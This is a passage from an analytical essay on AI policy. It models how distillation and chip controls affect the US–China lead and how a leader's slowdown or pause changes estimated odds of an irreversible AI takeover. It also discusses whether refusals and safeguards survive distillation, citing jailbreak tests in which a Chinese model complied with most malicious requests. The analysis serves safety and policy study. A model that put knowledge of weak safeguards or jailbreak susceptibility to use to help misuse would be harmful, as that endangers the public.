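Anthropic describes two scenarios to show what it thinks is at stake. In one, the United States tightens chip controls and disrupts distillation, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, with the lead growing. China has nothing comparable to that year's best models until 2029 or 2030. In the other, the US government leaves the loopholes open, and Chinese models trail by only a few months. China still gains the military and economic benefits because it deploys its slightly weaker models faster.

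Gan's formula gives a rough idea of what the first scenario would require. If the follower's own research is held constant, a steady lag of six months becomes 12 when $\delta$ falls by half and 24 when it falls by three quarters. Halving the follower's own research instead would raise the lag only to 6.8 months. This suggests that distillation and other leaks would matter much more than chips, which is the opposite of Lambert's view. But the result depends entirely on the assumption that diffusion supplies 80% of the follower's progress. The formula also treats diffusion and the follower's own research as separate, although a follower with fewer chips can make less use of what it copies.

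Anthropic's scenarios can't show how much distillation alone would affect a leader's advantage, because each one changes several things at once: chip smuggling, access to foreign data centres, distillation and the use of American models for research. Anthropic also sells such models and would benefit from the policies it recommends.

It argues for a large lead partly on safety grounds, saying that companies in a close race feel more pressure to skip precautions and that safety talks with China are more likely to succeed when the United States is well ahead. A leader can also use its lead to slow down, as AI Futures Project would like.

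### What a slowdown does to the followers

AI Futures Project argues that a slowdown in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. This is its reply to the usual objection that a rival would overtake a country that slowed down.

If the leader in the worked case slows to half its original speed, the gap narrows from 6 to 2.2. At that point, diffusion has weakened so much that the follower is moving at the same speed as the leader. The follower never overtakes, because its own research reaches only a fifth of the leader's original speed. In general, a leader keeps its place as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower could alone. However, a leader that has already slowed has less room to stop later, because the follower would catch up 6.8 months after a complete halt instead of 12.

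On these assumptions, a complete halt gains about a year at most, and how much that year helps depends on what happens afterwards. AI Futures Project's example puts the risk of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if the leader goes through the takeoff at full speed. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 80% with a follower racing alongside. A 12-month halt that the leader spends on safety research reduces that to 29%, provided that whoever finishes first can stop the other side from causing a disaster. If the follower carries on regardless, the chance falls only from 99% to 94%. A follower that has copied a leader's capabilities but not its safety research could therefore cancel most of the benefit.

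Distillation also affects when a leader should slow down. AI Futures Project would ideally limit the risk that companies may take each month, which would slow them most near the end of a takeoff, when the danger is greatest and the models can help most with safety research. Gan finds that if the follower keeps racing, such a limit raises the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because the follower catches up while both are at a dangerous level of capability. If the leader instead uses only 5% of its computing for capability research and 25% for safety throughout the takeoff, the chance falls to 41%. AI Futures Project acknowledges that more time at lower capability levels might be better if protection against theft and distillation is weak. Good protection would therefore give a leader more freedom to slow down near the end of the takeoff.

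If both countries observe a pause, the immediate race stops, but either could still restart secretly. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a follower that broke the agreement later would catch up faster. In Gan's example, it would need 12 months if it restarted at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two years, even though neither side's models had improved during the pause. A follower that relied less on diffusion would catch up even faster.

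The rules of a pause would also have to cover distillation. One of AI Futures Project's proposals requires companies to spend most of their computing on serving customers. A company could evade this by having an outside firm use that computing to generate and grade training data, or by training on its customers' conversations, so the proposal also has companies promise not to buy AI-generated data from others or train on customers' data. Even so, a company could stockpile its own models' outputs before the pause and use them as soon as training resumed.

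### Whether safeguards spread with capabilities

A follower may acquire a leader's capabilities without its precautions, as Anthropic and OpenAI have both warned. Some safeguards are separate programs that check requests and answers, and a student model can't learn these from the leader's answers. Others are refusals that the leader has trained into its model. A student could learn these, but only if whoever collects the training data asks dangerous questions and keeps the refusals. A follower that wants solutions to coding problems has little reason to do either. Some caution does carry over when the training data includes refusals and cautious answers, as it did from ChatGPT to the Berkeley student models.

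OpenAI is also concerned that a student could learn to attack computer systems from answers that are individually harmless. Its models help customers with programming and defensive security, which require some of the same skills as attacks. The company has been testing this by training students from the same pretrained model on different material. Some are trained only on what a customer would see, which is final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use. Others are also trained on the teacher's exact reasoning traces. The comparison should indicate how much hiding the traces protects a leader, at least for this skill.

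Tests of Chinese models are consistent with the claim that safeguards don't carry over. As Anthropic reports in *2028*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American reference models. Anthropic also cites an independent assessment in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons far less often than American frontier models did.

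Such tests don't show that distillation was the cause, because the companies also differ in how much work they put into safety. By Anthropic's count, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation as of 2025, and a developer that makes little effort to train refusals would probably do badly whether or not it used distillation. A proper test would compare two versions of one model, one trained on a leader's answers and one not, after giving both the same safety training.

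The origin of the weak safeguards matters less when a follower publishes its weights, because a skilled user can then remove them. Built-in refusals may still deter casual misuse. But if a leader withholds a model because it could be misused, and a follower later releases the weights of an equally capable one, people have only the follower's delay in which to prepare.
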